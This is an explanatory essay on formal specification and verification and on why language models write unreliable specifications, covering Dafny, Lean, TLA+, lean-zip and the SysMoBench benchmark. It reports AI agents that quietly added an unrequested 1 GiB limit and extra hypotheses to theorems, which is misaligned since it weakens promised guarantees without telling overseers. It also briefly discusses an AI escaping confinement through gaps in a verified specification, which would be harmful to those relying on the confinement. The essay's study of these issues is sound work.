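# Why language models are unreliable translators of formal specifications into code, and why correctness is hard to state

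## What specifications, programs and proofs of correctness are

A *formal specification* states in a logical language what a program must do, precisely enough for a machine to check code against it. Formal verification is the use of mathematical proof to establish that a program meets its formal specification. A *verifier* is a program that accepts code only if it can prove that the code meets its specification. Engineers have had such tools for decades but have mostly not used them. Wayne (2019), in *Why Don't People Use Formal Methods?*, observed that even most people who build medical devices and aircraft did not use them.

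Language models, which now write much of the world's new code, have revived interest in proving programs correct. A model can draft a program and its proof together, and nobody has to trust the model because the verifier rejects any proof that fails. But this still depends on having the right specification, which is hard to write.

### Correctness as a relation

A program can only be called correct relative to a statement of what it should do. A function that returns the smaller of two numbers is correct for someone who wanted the minimum but not for someone who wanted the maximum. *Design by Contract and Assertions*, part of the documentation for Eiffel, a programming language built around this idea, advises stating what the software should do before asking whether it does it. Everyday words are rarely precise enough for that. Wayne's example is "sorted", which doesn't specify what is being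 sorted or by what criterion. A usable definition is that a list of integers *l* is in ascending order if, for any two positions *i* and *j* with *i* < *j*, *l*[*i*] ≤ *l*[*j*].

*Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, 2026), a study of whether models can write specifications, defines the desired behaviour as a relation *R*, a set of pairs (*x*, *y*) in which *y* is an acceptable output for the input *x*. One input may have several acceptable outputs. The domain of *R* is the set of inputs that appear in at least one pair. A program *p* is correct with respect to *R* if (*x*, *p*(*x*)) belongs to *R* for every *x* in the domain. The definition does not restrict what the program does on inputs outside the domain, so it may crash on them and still be correct.

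In practice, people write the relation in two parts. The *precondition* defines which inputs are allowed, and the *postcondition* defines which outputs are acceptable for an allowed input. Whoever calls the function must make the precondition true, and whoever writes the function may rely on that and must make the postcondition true.

The guide to Verus, a verifier for the programming language Rust, gives an example of a function that needs a precondition. The function multiplies a number by eight by doubling it three times, and it stores the number in eight bits, which can hold only −128 to 127. Without a precondition, Verus rejects the function because an input of 100 would overflow at the first doubling. Limiting the input to the range −64 to 63 makes only the first doubling safe. With the input limited to −16 to 15, all three doublings fit and verification succeeds. Verus then rejects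 any call elsewhere in the program that passes a number outside that range, such as 20.

An *invariant* is a property that must stay true throughout a loop, or in every state a system can reach. Verifiers need invariants because a loop may run any number of times, so they cannot check every possible run separately. The tutorial for Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, uses a loop that starts a counter *i* at 0 and adds 1 while *i* < *n*, where *n* is not negative. Given the invariant 0 ≤ *i* ≤ *n*, Dafny checks that it holds on entry, and that if it holds before a pass through the loop, it still holds afterward. By induction, the invariant holds after any number of passes. When the loop stops, *i* < *n* is false, which together with the invariant means that *i* = *n*.

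Small changes to the invariant break the proof. The invariant 0 ≤ *i* < *n* fails because the last pass makes *i* equal to *n*. The invariant 0 ≤ *i* holds throughout the loop but is too weak, because it lets us conclude only that *i* ≥ *n* when the loop ends. Much of the work of proving code by hand is finding a property that the loop preserves and that is strong enough to be useful. Even a good invariant does not show that the loop ends, so Dafny also needs a quantity, here *n* − *i*, that decreases on every pass and cannot decrease forever.

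### An example: the larger of two integers

Suppose someone wants a function that returns the larger of two integers, *a* and *b*. It should work for any two integers, so it needs no precondition. A natural first postcondition is that the result is at least *a* and at least *b*. For the inputs 3 and 5, this allows the correct result, 5, but also 100. A function that returns |*a*| + |*b*| satisfies the postcondition for every pair of integers, so a verifier could accept it even though it returns 8 for 3 and 5.

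A second condition repairs the fault: the result equals *a* or equals *b*. Now the result must be one of the inputs, and neither input may exceed it, which leaves only the larger. (The University of Maryland's *Getting Started with Dafny*, a set of lecture notes, has the mirror image of this example, with a function for the smaller of two integers.) In Dafny the finished function looks like this, with each postcondition after the word `ensures` and the code between the outer braces:

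```
method Max(a: int, b: int) returns (m: int)
  ensures m >= a && m >= b
  ensures m == a || m == b
{
  if a >= b { m := a; } else { m := b; }
}
```

The first attempt was *too weak*, meaning it accepted some wrong behaviour. A specification is *too strong* if it rejects some right behaviour. One careless symbol can cause both faults. For the inputs 3 and 5, "the result is greater than *a* and greater than *b*" accepts 100 and rejects 5, the right result. A *vacuous* specification constrains so little that code can satisfy it without doing the job. The Dafny tutorial has a nearly vacuous example, an absolute-value function whose only postcondition is that the result is not negative, so code that always returns 0 satisfies it.

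All these faults are relative to the *intent*, which is what the people who want the program need it to do, whether or not anyone has written it down. A *faithful* specification accepts exactly the behaviour the intent allows. A specification can be loose without being faulty. The Maryland notes include a function that may return any whole number from 0 to *n* − 1. One implementation returns half of *n* and another returns 0, and both are correct. If the caller does not care which number comes back, the loose specification is the faithful one.

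### What a test shows and what a proof shows

A test runs the program on a chosen input and compares the output with an expected one. The faulty function that returns |*a*| + |*b*| passes tests on 0 and 5 and on 7 and 0. More tests would soon catch it, but no suite could try every input, because there are 2⁶⁴ possible pairs of 32-bit integers, about 18 quintillion. Agarwal and colleagues explain that passing a test suite shows that a program gives acceptable outputs for the inputs in the suite, while successful verification shows this for every input the precondition allows.

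A *proof* is a chain of machine-checkable logical steps that leads from the precondition and the meaning of the code to the postcondition. For `Max`, the proof has two cases. If *a* ≥ *b*, the code returns *a*, which is at least *a*, is at least *b* because *a* ≥ *b*, and equals one of the inputs. Otherwise, *b* is larger and the code returns *b*, so the same reasoning applies with *a* and *b* swapped. Every pair of integers falls under one of these cases, so two short arguments cover infinitely many inputs. The proof guarantees only what the specification states. It does not show how long the function takes to run, for example, because the postcondition does not mention time.

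### Two gaps

Code can fail to do what people want because the formal specification does not capture their intent, or because the code does not satisfy the specification. A proof of correctness can rule out only the second problem.

A proof connects formal objects, and a user's intent is not a formal object. *Towards Formal Verification of LLM-Generated Code from Natural Language Prompts* (Councilman, Fu and colleagues, 2025) describes a user's intent as the set of all programs the user would accept. The paper points out that no one can directly test whether a given program is in the set, since only the user knows what the set contains and the user may not be able to read the code. Its example is a request to create a file at a certain path, which leaves out the file's contents, owner and permissions. Someone could write those details down in logic, but whether the longer specification matched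 what the user wanted would be just as open a question.

According to the reference manual for Lean, a proof assistant, Lean can establish that a statement has a proof but not that it is the intended statement. *Asking the Right Question* (2026), an essay on using formal methods to oversee AI, argues that as arguments written by models outgrow what experts can review informally, the job left for humans is to check that the formal statement is the one they meant.

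The first gap is wider for some requirements than for others. Wayne argues that even when nobody knows exactly what a customer wants, it is safe to assume, for example, that the customer does not want random crashes or security holes. Verifiers can build in such requirements. Dafny, for instance, proves by default that code never divides by zero or reads past the end of an array. Requirements particular to one program have no default, so a person has to supply them.

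### How the main tools check code

Dafny is a programming language with built-in specifications. The programmer writes preconditions after the word `requires` and postconditions after `ensures`. The verifier runs as part of the compiler, so, according to the Dafny manual, programmers deal with its errors much as they deal with type errors. Dafny translates the program into an intermediate language called Boogie. Boogie generates logical formulas that, if true, guarantee that the code meets its specification, and an automatic solver called Z3 tries to prove them. Dafny checks each method separately, and when one method calls another, the solver uses the called method's specification and not its code. This keeps checking fast, but a weak postcondition can prevent Dafny from proving true facts about correct code. For example, if the postcondition of an absolute-value function guarantees only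 a non-negative result, Dafny cannot prove in a calling method that the absolute value of 3 is 3, even when the function is correct. A rejection can therefore mean that the code and specification disagree, or only that the solver did not find a proof, and it can be hard to tell which.

Verus applies the same approach to Rust, a language used for low-level systems code. Programmers write specifications and proofs in Rust's syntax. Rust's type system already determines most of what each part of a program may change in memory, so the formulas passed to Z3 are simpler. The solver can often prove basic arithmetic facts unaided, but it usually cannot do induction. The programmer has to write an inductive proof as a recursive function whose postcondition is the induction hypothesis. The compiler erases all specifications and proofs, so they do not slow the finished program.

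Lean is both a programming language and a proof assistant, a tool in which a person builds a proof interactively. The result is a proof term, a complete record of the argument, which a small program called the kernel checks. Lecture notes from MIT (2026) compare the proof term to a certificate in cryptography, in that a human, an AI or a *tactic* (a command that builds part of a proof automatically) may find it by any means before the kernel checks it. Leonardo de Moura created Z3 before he created Lean. According to slides from Lean (2026), Z3 helped Microsoft catch thousands of defects, but minor edits to the code broke proofs about whole programs. De Moura began Lean in 2013 to combine automatic and interactive proving. People can also use Lean to prove things about code in other languages. A tool called Aeneas, for instance, translates Rust into Lean for this purpose.

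Rocq, formerly called Coq, works in much the same way and is older. Rocq's history page traces it to a 1984 program by Thierry Coquand and Gérard Huet at the French research institute Inria. Users can write a specification into a function's type. In the introductory tour of Rocq, the type of a sorting function requires it to take a list and return another list, along with proofs that the new list is sorted and has the same elements as the original. The requirement about elements serves the same purpose as "equals *a* or equals *b*" in the specification for the larger of two integers. Without the requirement about elements, a function that always returned an empty list would qualify. Rocq can turn a finished development into an ordinary program in OCaml, Haskell or Scheme.

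TLA+, by contrast, is a language for modelling software above the level of code, as its creator, Lamport, describes it in *A High-Level View of TLA+*. Engineers use it mostly for concurrent and distributed systems, in which several processes run at once and often communicate by messages. A model consists of an initial condition, which gives the possible starting states, and a next-state relation, which gives the steps the system may take. Engineers then choose properties to check, most often invariants such as "no two processes ever hold the same lock", and a tool called a model checker looks for violations among the states the model can reach. This can expose a flawed design before anyone writes code. It does not prevent coding errors, as Lamport acknowledges, so a team that has checked its model still has to check *conformance*, the agreement between a formal model and what the running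 system does.

### How a language model produces code

Developers train a language model on a very large body of text, much of it code. The model writes a program one token (a word or a fragment of one) at a time. It computes a probability for each possible next token from all the text so far, and the software around it picks one, appends it and repeats the process. Further training rewards answers that people prefer or that pass automatic checks. Current models also work through a problem at length before answering, and many can run tools, read the error messages and revise their code. Unlike a compiler, a language model does not translate by fixed rules designed to preserve meaning. It may produce a correct program from a specification on one attempt and an incorrect one on the next, so assurance that a program is correct has to come from a check outside the model.

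To get code that deserves trust, someone therefore first writes down what a correct program must do, including the *conventions*, the unwritten rules that practitioners in a field or on a project follow. Someone then checks that the formal specification matches the intent. Next, a model turns the specification into code. In the simpler case, only tests are available to catch its mistakes. In *verified code generation*, the model also produces a machine-checked proof that the code meets the specification. Models can now do this for most small programs. Whole systems require all of these steps at once, across many interacting parts. Finally, the reader of the result has to judge what "verified" covers.

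## Writing down what a correct program must do

A specification must be worded so that no program can satisfy it without doing what its author intended. Writing one takes several attempts even for sorting, which most programmers could describe in one sentence.

### Sorting

A sorting function takes a list of integers *l* and returns a list *r*. Requiring only that *r* be in ascending order is too weak a postcondition. As with the sorting function in Rocq's tour, a function could satisfy it by returning an empty list, or the list 1, 2, 3, whatever the input.

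The postcondition therefore has to relate the output to the input. "*r* has the same elements as *l*" is better, but if it means only that the same values appear in both lists, the function may turn 3, 1, 3 into 1, 3. The usual remedy is to require that every integer occur in *r* exactly as many times as in *l*. Together, the order and count requirements allow only one output for each list of integers, because the smallest value must come first, as many times as it occurs in *l*, then the next smallest, and so on.

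Sorting records is harder to specify because different records can have the same key. If a program sorts emails by sender, the postcondition allows emails from the same sender to appear in any order. A *stable* sort keeps such ties in their original order. Someone who sorts emails by date and then by sender probably expects each sender's emails to stay in date order, and only a stable sort guarantees that. Formally, for every sender *k*, the emails from *k* must form the same sequence in *r* as in *l*. This condition is too strong for a caller who doesn't care about ties, because it rules out the usual forms of quicksort and heapsort, two of the most common sorting methods.

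Floating-point numbers include a special value, NaN ("not a number"), for results such as 0 divided by 0. Both NaN ≤ 1 and 1 ≤ NaN are false, so a list that contains NaN and 1 has no ascending order. No program can therefore satisfy a sorting specification unless a precondition excludes NaN.

All these conditions concern the output, but a caller may also care about speed, memory use, and whether the function changes its input. Insertion sort satisfies them all, but on a million numbers in descending order it makes about 500 billion comparisons, while merge sort needs at most about 20 million. Merge sort usually needs a second array as long as the first, and a small device may not have room for it. Some functions save memory by rearranging the caller's array, but this destroys the original order, which the caller may still need. In Dafny, a method may change existing memory only if its specification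 lists that memory, so whoever writes the specification must decide whether to allow this.

The function should also finish, which can be hard to prove. In *Comments on Social Processes and Proofs* (1979), a set of letters to the journal *Communications of the ACM*, the computer scientist W. D. Maurer describes an 11-line program that sorts 100 numbers. An index *I* moves along the list. If two neighbours are out of order, the program swaps them and steps back; otherwise it steps forward. A colleague of Maurer's, an expert in verification, could not work out why the program stops, since *I* moves in both directions. Maurer explained it using the quantity 2*U* − *I* + 99, where *U* is the number of pairs, adjacent or not, that are out of order. This total falls by 1 with each step forward, which raises *I* by 1, and with each swap and step back, which lowers both *U* and *I* by 1. A swap at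 the start of the list, where the program cannot step back, lowers the total by 3. The total is never negative, so the loop must end.

### Compression and lean-zip

The main requirement for a compression library can be written in one line: *decompress*(*compress*(*d*)) = *d* for every sequence of bytes *d*. A library whose two functions return their input unchanged has this *round-trip* property without compressing anything.

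No program could satisfy a further requirement that the compressed version always be shorter. There are 2ⁿ strings of *n* bits and only 2ⁿ − 1 shorter strings, so at least two of the originals would share a compressed version, and decompression could restore only one of them. A specification can instead limit how much the data may grow. Deutsch's *DEFLATE Compressed Data Format Specification version 1.3*, the standard used in ZIP files and PNG images, gives a worst case of 5 extra bytes for every 32 kilobytes.

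Real compressors have failed this requirement by making files larger, even though the original could still be recovered. VirtualDub, the blog of a video-processing program, describes how the compressor in Microsoft's .NET Framework enlarged a music file from 1,439,439 bytes to 2,114,778, an increase of 47%. Another program then decompressed the larger file correctly. The compressor had assigned 14-bit codes to most byte values, which take only 8 bits each uncompressed.

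The round-trip property also doesn't guarantee compatibility with other programs. A library could satisfy it using a private format, but browsers, web servers and Git exchange DEFLATE data and couldn't read that library's output. A specification for a usable library therefore needs a formal description of DEFLATE. The compressor must produce only valid DEFLATE data, and the decompressor must correctly decode all valid data, including data from other compressors. The specification must also define how the decompressor handles invalid data, since attackers may supply it.

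A formal description of the DEFLATE format may not match the standard it describes. Senjak's doctoral thesis (2018) gives one in Coq, with a compression algorithm and a proof that compression is the inverse of decompression. The original standard is in English, so Senjak could not prove that the formal version matched it and instead tested the formal version on sample files. The standard also leaves some cases unspecified, so whoever formalises it has to choose a behaviour for them. Project Nayuki's *Unspecified edge cases in the DEFLATE standard* lists those that a programmer found while writing a decompressor from the standard alone.

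lean-zip is a compression library written in Lean. De Moura (2026), in *When AI Writes the World’s Software, Who Verifies It?*, explains its origin. Kim Morrison, an engineer at the organisation that develops Lean, had an AI agent convert zlib, a widely used C library for DEFLATE, with minimal human guidance. The main theorem covers every compression level and every input *d* smaller than 1 GiB (1,024³ bytes). For these, decompressing the compressed version of *d* succeeds and returns *d*. According to AI Engineer (2026), a write-up of a conference talk, the proof runs to 32,000 lines.

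No user asked for the 1 GiB limit. Lean generally requires proof that a function terminates, and one common device is to give the function a counter, or *fuel*, that runs down with each step. De Moura explains that the limit bounds the fuel, and that a human engineer would probably have eliminated it. By June 2026, slides from Lean stated the theorem with the maximum output size as a parameter. UW PLSE's *Autoformalizing Double Rounding* (2026) describes a similar case. A University of Washington researcher used an agent to formalise theorems about rounding, and noticed only while double-checking its work that it had added hypotheses to some of them. An extra hypothesis can only make a theorem easier to prove, and a verifier cannot detect that it is unwanted.

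lean-zip's main theorem would also hold for a pair of functions that do nothing. De Moura's evidence that the library behaves like zlib is that it passed zlib's existing tests. kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes a further check, in which an AI agent ran the library about 105 million times on generated inputs. The agent found no memory errors in the verified code. It did crash the part that reads ZIP archives, using a 156-byte file whose header claimed a size of several exabytes. The program tried to reserve that much memory. lean-zip has no theorems about that part, so the crash contradicted nothing that anyone had proved. The agent also found a buffer overflow in Lean's runtime, the supporting C++ code that every Lean proof takes for granted.

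De Moura's suggested shortcut for writing a specification is to use a slow program that is obviously correct and prove that the fast one is equivalent. This suits decompression, where each valid input has one right output, but not compression, because a compressor that had to match the slow program byte for byte could never compress better than that program.

### A queue that several threads share

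A *concurrent queue* holds items that some threads (parts of a program that run at the same time) add and others remove. If only one thread uses the queue, the specification is simple, since items leave in the order they arrived, but with several threads, whoever writes it has to make choices that good engineers disagree about.

A correct program must at least be memory-safe, which means, for example, that no thread reads memory after another has freed it. Violations cause crashes and security holes, and Rust's type system prevents many of them. But memory safety is far from sufficient, since a queue that discards every item can be memory-safe.

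Ordering is less clear-cut, because two threads may add items at overlapping times. A strict and common choice is *linearizability*, which requires each operation to appear to take effect at a single instant between its start and its finish. If one thread finishes adding *A* before another starts adding *B*, *A* must leave first. If the additions overlap, either order is acceptable. Callers can then reason as if operations happened one at a time. A weaker specification preserves only the order of items from the same thread. This allows faster designs, in which each thread adds to its own section of the queue, and suffices for a pool of unrelated jobs. It could cause trouble in a bank, where one thread's withdrawal may depend on another's deposit.

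The specification may also require *lock freedom*. The simplest concurrent queue has a lock that admits one thread at a time, which makes the code easier to write and to prove correct. But if the operating system pauses the thread that holds the lock, every other thread has to wait to use the queue. In a lock-free queue, some thread can always complete its operation, however long the others pause. Code that must never wait for a paused thread, such as an interrupt handler, needs a guarantee of this kind. However, a lock-free algorithm is much more difficult. For instance, it must work out when it is safe to free an item that another thread may still be reading. A postcondition cannot express lock freedom, because it only constrains the results of operations that finish.

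A *memory model* defines when one thread's writes become visible to another. Suppose a thread writes an item into a slot and then sets a flag to mark the slot as full. Compilers and many processors may reorder these steps, so another thread may see the flag first and read garbage. Proofs are much simpler if they assume that all threads see all writes in a single order, and this assumption may be sensible for checking the basic algorithm. But a library meant for ordinary hardware needs a proof that uses the weaker memory model of its programming language.

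Adding an item to a queue may require memory the system doesn't have. Stopping the program is simple, and reasonable if it couldn't continue anyway. An operating system can't do that, so its queue should return an error and leave the existing items unchanged, although every caller then has to handle the error. A queue with a fixed capacity avoids the problem but may fill up, so the specification must define whether an attempt to add an item to a full queue waits, fails or replaces an old item.

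None of these choices follows from the word "queue". Experienced engineers often make them by following unwritten conventions, but a model asked for "a correct concurrent queue" has to guess.

### Constant-time execution

Suppose a server compares a secret 16-byte code with a user's guess, one byte at a time, and stops at the first mismatch. It always gives the right answer, but it takes slightly longer to reject a guess whose first byte is correct, so an attacker who can measure the difference can find the code one byte at a time. That takes at most 16 × 256 = 4,096 guesses, compared with up to 2¹²⁸ without the leak.

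Cryptographers want *constant-time* code, in which secrets affect neither the branches a program takes nor the memory addresses it uses. Preconditions and postconditions cannot express this, because a comparison that leaks secrets through its timing can return the same output as a safe one for every input, and both then satisfy the same input–output specifications. The definition has to compare two runs. For any public input *p* and any two secrets *s*₁ and *s*₂, it requires *trace*(*p*, *s*₁) = *trace*(*p*, *s*₂), where the trace is the sequence of branches taken and addresses used.

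Ordinary programming languages such as C and Rust don't let programmers state this condition, and their compilers do not preserve it. A compiler may insert a branch into branch-free code because the program still computes the same result. De Moura argues that a verification platform needs specialised sublanguages for timing, memory layout and other low-level details. Even then, the proof depends on a model of the processor. If division takes longer for some numbers than for others, two runs with equal traces may still take different times.

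De Moura imagines an AI that rewrites a library for encrypting web traffic and adds a branch that depends on the key. The code passes every test. Trying to prove constant-time behaviour would expose the fault, but someone first has to know that the library needs that property.

### From databases to user interfaces

*Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (Keles, 2026) argues that exact definitions become harder to create as software gets closer to its users. Keles compares a database to a car's engine, which is complex inside but has a simple interface. The user interface is like the seat, whose design depends on guidelines, user demands and aesthetic choices but has no formula. Keles thinks that no uniform notion of correctness is possible for this kind of software and that trying to verify it formally is hopeless.

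Databases have short, useful properties to prove. De Moura's examples for SQLite, a database found in every smartphone, are that a crash during a write cannot corrupt the data and that readers never see half of a transaction. Parsers, which turn text into structured data, also have natural specifications, often a grammar and a round-trip requirement that writing the data out as text and parsing it again gives back the same data.

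Components do not divide cleanly into those that can be specified exactly and those that cannot. JSON, a common text format for data, has a grammar that fits on a page, but the standard does not settle what a parser should do when the same name appears twice in an object. Some parsers keep the last value and others report an error. A database has to be fast enough on the queries people run, and "fast enough" has no short definition. User interfaces do have some exact requirements. The balance on the screen should equal the balance in the database, every button should be reachable from the keyboard, and accessibility guidelines set a minimum contrast of 4.5 to 1 between ordinary text and its background. So it makes more sense to ask which properties of a component can be stated exactly than whether the component can be verified.

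Keles largely accepts this, granting that even the vaguest software has some attributes that people can state. He recommends that people say which properties of the software they verified instead of calling it "formally verified". Proving a few properties is often worthwhile. For example, a proof that a banking app never shows one customer another's account would be valuable even though nobody can define a good banking app.

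### The objection that nobody reads the proofs

Doubts about specifying real software go back decades. In *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979), De Millo, Lipton and Perlis argued that program verification was bound to fail. In their view, mathematicians come to trust a theorem through a social process of explaining the proof to colleagues, restating it in their own terms, generalising it and using it elsewhere. Alfred Kempe's 1879 proof that four colours suffice for any map stood for 11 years until another mathematician found the flaw. They argued that proofs about programs never go through this process because they are long and shallow, so nobody reads them.

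The paper also criticizes specifications. A program is formal but its requirements are informal, so getting from one to the other must involve an informal step. Specifications for real systems are often about as large as the systems themselves, and they change daily or hourly. The payroll of the French national railway, for example, involved more than 3,000 pay rates. The paper cites an estimate that more than half the code in production systems consists of user interfaces and error messages, which it calls unverifiable by definition. When a program fails its check, programmers adjust the program and the specification in light of each other, so the two are no longer independent.

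In the letters that followed, Maurer agreed that no proof can establish what users want. A verified program may still send out a check for $0.00 if its specification doesn't rule that out. Maurer therefore argued for checking the specification informally and then proving that the program meets it. Maurer also denied that large proofs are hopeless. If a program has *n* subroutines, and each caller relies only on a subroutine's stated conditions, the work divides into *n* + 1 separate proofs. To the objection that such proofs are unreadable, Maurer replied that nobody reads the machine code a compiler produces either.

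Another correspondent, Joshua Turner, supported the critics, writing that a machine-readable specification is itself a kind of program and is open to the same errors. In *Letter to the Editor* (1979), Lamport compared a program with no demonstration of its correctness to a mathematical conjecture. In a later note on the letter, Lamport credits De Millo and colleagues with excellent observations but objects that they presented a false choice between engineering that ignores verification and a hopelessly naive kind of verification.

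The complaint about unread proofs no longer holds up well, because Lean's kernel checks lean-zip's 32,000 lines and nobody needs to read them. In their response to the letters, De Millo and colleagues also said there was no objective evidence that verification worked as well as ad hoc testing. The 105 million runs of lean-zip are some evidence that verification prevents errors, at least of the kinds those runs could detect.

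People still have to read the specifications, however, and here the social argument holds up well. Keles points out that CompCert, a verified C compiler, and seL4, a verified operating-system kernel, went through extensive peer review, other researchers built on them, and people found bugs. De Millo and colleagues described a similar process for theorems. Keles guesses that AI has increased the volume of "formally verified" software perhaps a thousandfold, and most of it is unlikely to get such scrutiny. Specialists make mistakes too. Symbolic Software's *The Verification Facade* (2026) counts 16 vulnerabilities across six projects from a company that develops verified cryptography, and wrong formal specifications are among the causes.

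### Correct relative to a model of the world

On October 5, 1960, an American early-warning station in Greenland reported a large number of incoming Soviet missiles. The moon had risen and was reflecting the station's radar signals. The officers who assessed the threat doubted the report, partly because the Soviet leader, Khrushchev, was in New York. *The Limits of Correctness* (Smith, 1985) argues that proving the system correct would not have prevented the false alarm.

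Smith argues that people write both the program and the specification in terms of a *model*, a simplified picture of the world. A model of traffic, for example, may include how long cars take to cross a junction but not the tempers of taxi drivers. A proof shows that the program and the specification agree, which Smith calls *relative consistency*. It does not show that the model fits the world, and no model can include everything. The warning system's program could have satisfied an exact specification of which radar signals indicated missiles and still sounded the alarm at moonrise if the designers had not thought of the moon.

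Smith also shows how hard it is to capture a simple intention. Suppose a program should factor a number *C* by finding *A* and *B* such that *A* × *B* = *C*. Given 14, it may return 1 and 14. Forbidding 1 as a factor still allows −1 and −14. Smith stops there, but requiring both factors to be greater than 1 leaves no answer for a prime such as 7, so the specification also needs a precondition that excludes primes.

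Correctness is even harder to specify for physical objects. Smith imagines a contract for a refrigerator that must stay between 3 and 6 degrees Celsius, use at most 200 watts and hold half a cubic metre. A cold plastic bag might meet these terms, and a good refrigerator might fail them if the customer unplugs it or runs a toaster inside it. People use common sense to fill in many conditions that ordinary contracts leave unstated, but a verifier uses only the conditions in the specification.

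Smith concludes that computer scientists should drop the word "correctness". That goes further than the argument requires, since "correct with respect to this specification" is accurate. Smith acknowledges that attempting a proof is useful because it forces people to make their model explicit, and many simple bugs come from vagueness about the model. But the model itself has to be tested against the world, and a simulation can't do this because its designers build it from the same kind of model. Egdaylight, a blogger on the history of computing, quotes Smith alongside Nancy Leveson, a system safety specialist who claims that "virtually all accidents involving software stem from unsafe requirements."

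### Proving that an AI system is safe

Smith's problem is most severe for proposals to prove that AI systems will not cause harm. In 2024, Dalrymple and others set out an approach called "guaranteed safe AI". In this approach, a world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a proof that the system satisfies the specification relative to the world model.

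*Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, an essay on proposals of this kind, objects that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of symbolic rules. Even with such rules, it argues, it would be very hard to get models and data accurate enough for strong guarantees about AI systems in the real world. One commenter called this a fairly reasonable criticism of the more extreme claims by Steve Omohundro and Max Tegmark, who have argued that provable safety is the only path to controllable AI. But the commenter complained that the essay treats the approach of Dalrymple and others as essentially the same and does not engage with its details.

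Omohundro argues that safety analyses need formal models at every level, from chips and software up to society. An analysis of self-driving cars, for example, would have to cover criminals taking control of many vehicles to block roads for extortion. Manufacturers would then publish certificates that a machine can check.

Dalrymple and others answer part of Smith's objection by making the world model a separate component that people can examine and criticise. The world model may also include probabilities, so it need not predict everything exactly. But somebody still has to write down which effects on the world are acceptable, and that is much harder than specifying a refrigerator. Some supporters of formal methods in AI security make the more modest proposal of treating proof as one layer of defence among several. A proof that the software confining an AI system meets its specification would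 rule out escapes that exploit a mismatch between the software and the specification, but the system could still escape through something the specification left out, such as a leak through timing.

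## Conventions that nobody writes down

At 3:25, an English speaker may say "twenty-five past three" but not "five minutes before half past three". English speakers avoid the longer phrase only by convention, since it is grammatical and accurate, and its equivalent is normal in German.

Programming has conventions of the same kind. A function that checks a password could also write the password to a log file. A specification that covers only the function's result permits this, but no experienced web developer would accept the code. Conventions also differ between communities. When an operation fails, Go code usually returns an error value alongside the result, while Python code usually raises an exception.

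Language models learn the rules of a language and the habits of its users from the same examples, so a model may fill a gap in a specification with whatever is usual. This works well in typical cases. For example, a model asked for Python code that reads a file will usually write code that also closes it, because most examples do. Filling gaps this way should work badly where a project's conventions are unusual, and the mistakes should be hard to spot because the code resembles so much correct code.

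### Reciting the textbook

Some of the best evidence comes from asking models to write specifications from code, which shows whether a model describes the system it was given or a typical system of that kind.

Etcd is a database that clusters of machines use to store their configuration. Its servers stay in agreement using a published protocol called Raft. According to an article for SIGOPS, a professional group for operating-systems researchers, a research team asked Claude, Anthropic's model, for a TLA+ specification of Etcd's version of Raft. The result had valid syntax, ran in the model checker and looked polished, but it had little to do with Etcd. Claude had reproduced the specification from the appendix of the Raft paper.

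*SysMoBench* (Cheng, Tang and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark that measures this difference. It covers eleven systems, ranging from 175 to 5,360 lines of code. Four are parts of an operating system called Asterinas, such as its locks. The others are distributed systems, including Etcd, the leader election in ZooKeeper (a service that coordinates clusters), and a Raft module for the database Redis. Each task lists the actions that the specification must include and the details it should leave out. The instructions for Etcd mention a preliminary round of voting that is not in the original Raft paper.

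The benchmark then applies four checks:

- Syntax: a parser tests whether the specification is valid TLA+.
- Runtime: the model checker runs the specification and records which actions it can reach without errors.
- Conformance: the benchmark logs real runs of the system and tests whether the specification allows the recorded steps.
- Invariants: the model checker tests whether the specification has the properties that the benchmark's designers supply for each system.

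A specification that Claude Sonnet wrote for ZooKeeper's leader election did not conform to the code in two places. ZooKeeper's servers choose a leader by sending each other votes, which they may change during the election. In the code, each server keeps a map with one entry per sender, so a new vote overwrites the sender's old one. Sonnet's specification instead added each new vote to a set, a common pattern in formal-methods textbooks: *recvVotes*′ = *recvVotes* ∪ {*newVote*}, where the prime marks the value after the step. Suppose server 2 votes for server 1 and then switches to server 3. The code keeps only the vote for server 3, while the specification keeps both. A later count of votes can then lead the specification into states the real system never enters, so a model checker may report faults that ZooKeeper doesn't have.

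The other fault concerned the number that identifies each round of voting. When a ZooKeeper server receives a message from a later round, it first raises its own round number to match and then processes the message. Sonnet merged these steps into one condition that lets a server process a message only if the message's round number is no greater than the server's. If the server is in round 1 and the message comes from round 2, the condition 2 ≤ 1 is false and the specification blocks the message. This situation occurs in every election in the real system, but a model checker using Sonnet's specification would never examine what happens next.

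In the 2025 tests, four leading models did well on the simplest lock. When the researchers gave the models Etcd's source code and asked directly for a specification, only Claude Sonnet 4 produced valid TLA+, and it scored under 8% on conformance. In the 2026 results in the SIGOPS article, most models scored near 100% on syntax, but the leading ones averaged only about 46% on conformance and 41% on invariants. On invariants, the weakest model scored 16% and Gemini 3.1 scored 81%.

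This pattern fits the fluency analogy, but the distributed systems are also mostly larger and more complex than the locks, which alone could explain the low scores. Size does not seem to be the whole explanation, because the 2025 models also did poorly on the three of the eleven systems that were generated by a compiler called PGo, and two of those have fewer than 300 lines. Cheng and colleagues point to the PGo systems' repetitive code and meaningless variable names, which make them look unlike code that people write.

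A reviewer of *SysMoBench* on the blog Muratbuffalo asks whether the conformance score penalises good abstraction, since a specification that leaves out irrelevant mechanics may match the logs less closely than a line-by-line translation. Some of the shortfall may therefore be harmless, but the ZooKeeper faults are not, because they change which elections can happen. The reviewer also notes that people had already decided what to model and which invariants matter, which is arguably the hardest part of the work.

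The low averages are for models that write a specification from a prompt. Agents that can explore the code and run tools do far better. The team behind the benchmark also built Specula, an agent that reads a system's repository, decides what to model, then writes and checks the specification. According to SIGOPS, it gets full marks on conformance and invariants for all the current tasks. *Specula* (2026) reports that the agent, using Claude Opus 4.8, checked 48 open-source systems, including MongoDB and Etcd, and found 249 bugs, all of which also occurred when the real code ran.

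So a model can overcome the tendency to recite if it can compare its specification with the system's recorded behaviour and so find out where the textbook is wrong. Specula has a running system to compare against, but someone who asks a model to write new code from a specification may have nothing that shows what the missing conventions are.

### Habit against a stated rule

A model can reasonably fill a gap in its instructions with a habit, but following the habit when the instructions say otherwise is a more serious fault. Researchers tested for this directly in 2023. Python allows a program to swap the names of built-in functions, so that `len` prints text and `print` measures length. Miceli-Barone and colleagues put such a swap at the start of a program and found that models still preferred to continue it with each name in its usual role. Larger models were often more confident in the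 wrong answer. Wu and colleagues found that GPT-4 did worse when given a version of Python that numbers list positions from 1 instead of 0. These models are long out of date and, unlike current ones, did not reason at length before answering.

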